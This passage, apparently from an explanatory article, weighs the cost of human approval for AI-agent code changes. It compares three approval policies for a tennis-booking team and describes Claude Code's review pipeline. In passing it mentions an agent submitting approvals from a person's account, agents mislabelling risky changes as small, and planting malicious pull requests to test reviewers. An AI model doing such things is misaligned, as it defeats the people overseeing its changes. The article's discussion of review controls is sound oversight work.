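| **Damage avoided, on average** | **0.002 hours** | **4 hours** |

Approving the documentation fix takes the team 15 minutes of work and saves about 7 seconds on average. Even a perfect approver would save only 14 seconds. Approving the permissions change takes 42 minutes of work and saves 4 hours. That approval would be worthwhile even if the change waited 50 hours, roughly the median for reviewed mixed changes in AIDev, because the work would rise to only 3 hours.

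For the permissions change, the approval costs more than it saves if an inattentive approver lowers *q* from 50 percent to below about 9 percent. If an agent submits the approval from a person's account, as happened at Bashi, *q* may describe the agent's reading of the change rather than the person's.

A second approval is worth less than the first, because the second approver can only catch problems the first missed. If the second approver also notices half of the problems and reads the change independently, the extra approval saves another 2 hours and takes 0.7 hours. If they approve only because a colleague already has, the extra approval saves nothing. Requiring two approvals for a permissions change therefore makes sense only if both people read it.

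#### Finding the numbers

A team can get *w* from the timestamps on its pull requests and *r* by asking reviewers. The other values are harder to find. Past incidents give a rough idea of *p* and *D*, although a small team may have had no incidents.

The team can estimate *q* by planting mistakes. Anthropic's security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes, according to Clinton, and the same method would work on people. One member of the tennis team could prepare ten pull requests over a few months, each with one harmful line, and count how many the others stop. They should do this in a copy of the repository with no production secrets, in case someone approves one. Ten tests would give only a rough estimate, but a better one than guessing 50 percent.

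The formula counts only damage that would happen after the approval, so for a merge approval it excludes the harm from a secret that the test job has already leaked. It also treats a 1 in 50 chance of losing 400 hours as equal to a certain loss of 8 hours. A small company that couldn't survive losing its customers' bookings might reasonably spend more than 8 hours to avoid that risk.

### Three policies

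Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that the tennis team's agents submit 95 documentation fixes and 5 permissions changes in a month. The team could require human approval for every merge, only for risky merges, or only for each day's deployment.

For the deployment approval, assume 20 releases of five changes each, with each change waiting 4 hours. The wait does less harm because colleagues and agents can already build on the merged code, so *k* falls to 0.01. But the approver reads all five changes in each release together and notices only 30 percent of the problems.

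| Policy | Work spent in a month | Damage avoided, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every merge | 27.25 hours | 20.2 hours |
| Approve merges that change permissions | 3.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Merge freely and approve each deployment | 11.25 hours | 12.1 hours |

#### Approving everything

Requiring approval for every merge takes almost 24 hours more than requiring it only for risky changes, and prevents about 12 more minutes of damage. Requiring it for the documentation fixes would be justified only if their chance of causing harm were at least 1 in 80, rather than 1 in 10,000.

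The table may overstate this policy's benefit, because it assumes that the approver is as attentive after 95 dull changes as before them. If *q* fell to 30 percent, the policy would avoid only 12.1 hours of damage.

Its one advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what is risky. For a team whose agents submit three changes a week, that may be worth the extra clicks.

Having people approve every change becomes impractical at a large company. Anthropic (2026) says it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. At one minute each, approving 30,000 changes would take 500 hours a day.

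#### Approving by file path and access to secrets

Under the second policy, a change waits for a person's approval if it touches a listed file or if its code would run with secrets that matter. The tennis team's `CODEOWNERS` file already lists those files. A new test should wait for approval before CI runs it if `test.yml` uses a real database password, but it can run immediately if the job has only an empty temporary database.

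The danger is that a harmful change may be in a file nobody listed. If one of the five permissions changes were in an unlisted file, the policy would prevent 16 hours of damage instead of 20.

The team that develops Claude Code uses a more flexible version, in which a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from no one, one person or two (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Changes to some file paths need a person's approval whatever the classifier decides. This fixed list is sensible because a classifier can make mistakes and an agent might describe a risky change as a small one.

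Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes the same move away from having people review everything. Claude now checks style, bugs and tests, and people review code where their knowledge of the subject matters. At the tennis service, that code would include the rules for late-evening bookings as well as cloud permissions.

Anthropic also has people check a sample of the automatic approvals, drawn more heavily from riskier changes. The tennis team could read 10 of its 95 documentation fixes each month after merging them. This would take half an hour, delay nothing, and show whether agents had started to put other edits into "documentation" changes.

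#### Merging freely and holding deployment

The third policy lets agents merge without waiting, and puts the tests and the human decision between the merge and production. The tennis team could write `deploy.yml` like this:

```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
jobs:
  test:
    steps:
      # (setup steps omitted)
      - run: pytest
  deploy:
    needs: test
    environment: production
    steps:
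      # (setup steps omitted)
      - run: terraform apply -input=false tfplan
```

The `deploy` job starts only after the tests pass and a required reviewer approves. If the team ran the tests on a schedule, one run could cover several merges and save computing time, which can be a serious expense for companies with many agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of CI jobs at the company grew 25-fold in six months.

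The disadvantage is that a bad change is in `main` before anyone finds it. Other agents may start from the broken code, and someone has to work out which of the day's merges to revert. Unread code also runs from `main`, so limiting an environment to `main` no longer protects its secrets from that code, and the required reviewer is the only remaining protection.

Anthropic's Claude Code team merges quickly, but it hasn't moved its required tests to after the merge. According to Wang, a change goes through these steps:

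1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff without the first agent's conversation.
2. On the pull request, required tests, a code review by agents and a separate security review must all pass. The classifier decides how many people have to approve.
3. A merge queue runs the checks again on the latest `main`.
4. After the merge, the new code usually stays behind a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off. Anthropic's employees use it first.
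5. The team releases it gradually, beginning with users who have chosen the newest versions. If something breaks, the team turns off the flag or reverts the change.

Anthropic also does some automatic testing between the merge and production. Clinton says the company is adding continuous AI-driven scans of its staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. These look for security problems that appear only when several services run together, such as one service relying on an identity check that another never made. The scans supplement the earlier tests.

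From June to September 2026, merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The team changed several things at once, so it's unclear which one helped. But the figures show that a team can require less human review without having to revert a larger share of its changes.

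Wang's team measures how many people approve each pull request and how long changes wait for approval. If reverts or incidents rise, the team takes that as a sign that it has only moved work from reviewing changes to repairing them. The tennis team could use the same measures to decide whether to drop an approval.

Claude Code's approach depends on being able to undo a release quickly. A flag could switch off the tennis service's new time-zone code in seconds, but that wouldn't put 412 bookings back on the right day after the repair script had moved them twice. The tennis team could therefore let changes to pages and text merge without approval and wait for the daily release. A person should still approve any change to stored data, permissions or workflows before it merges, because a quick rollback may not repair the damage.
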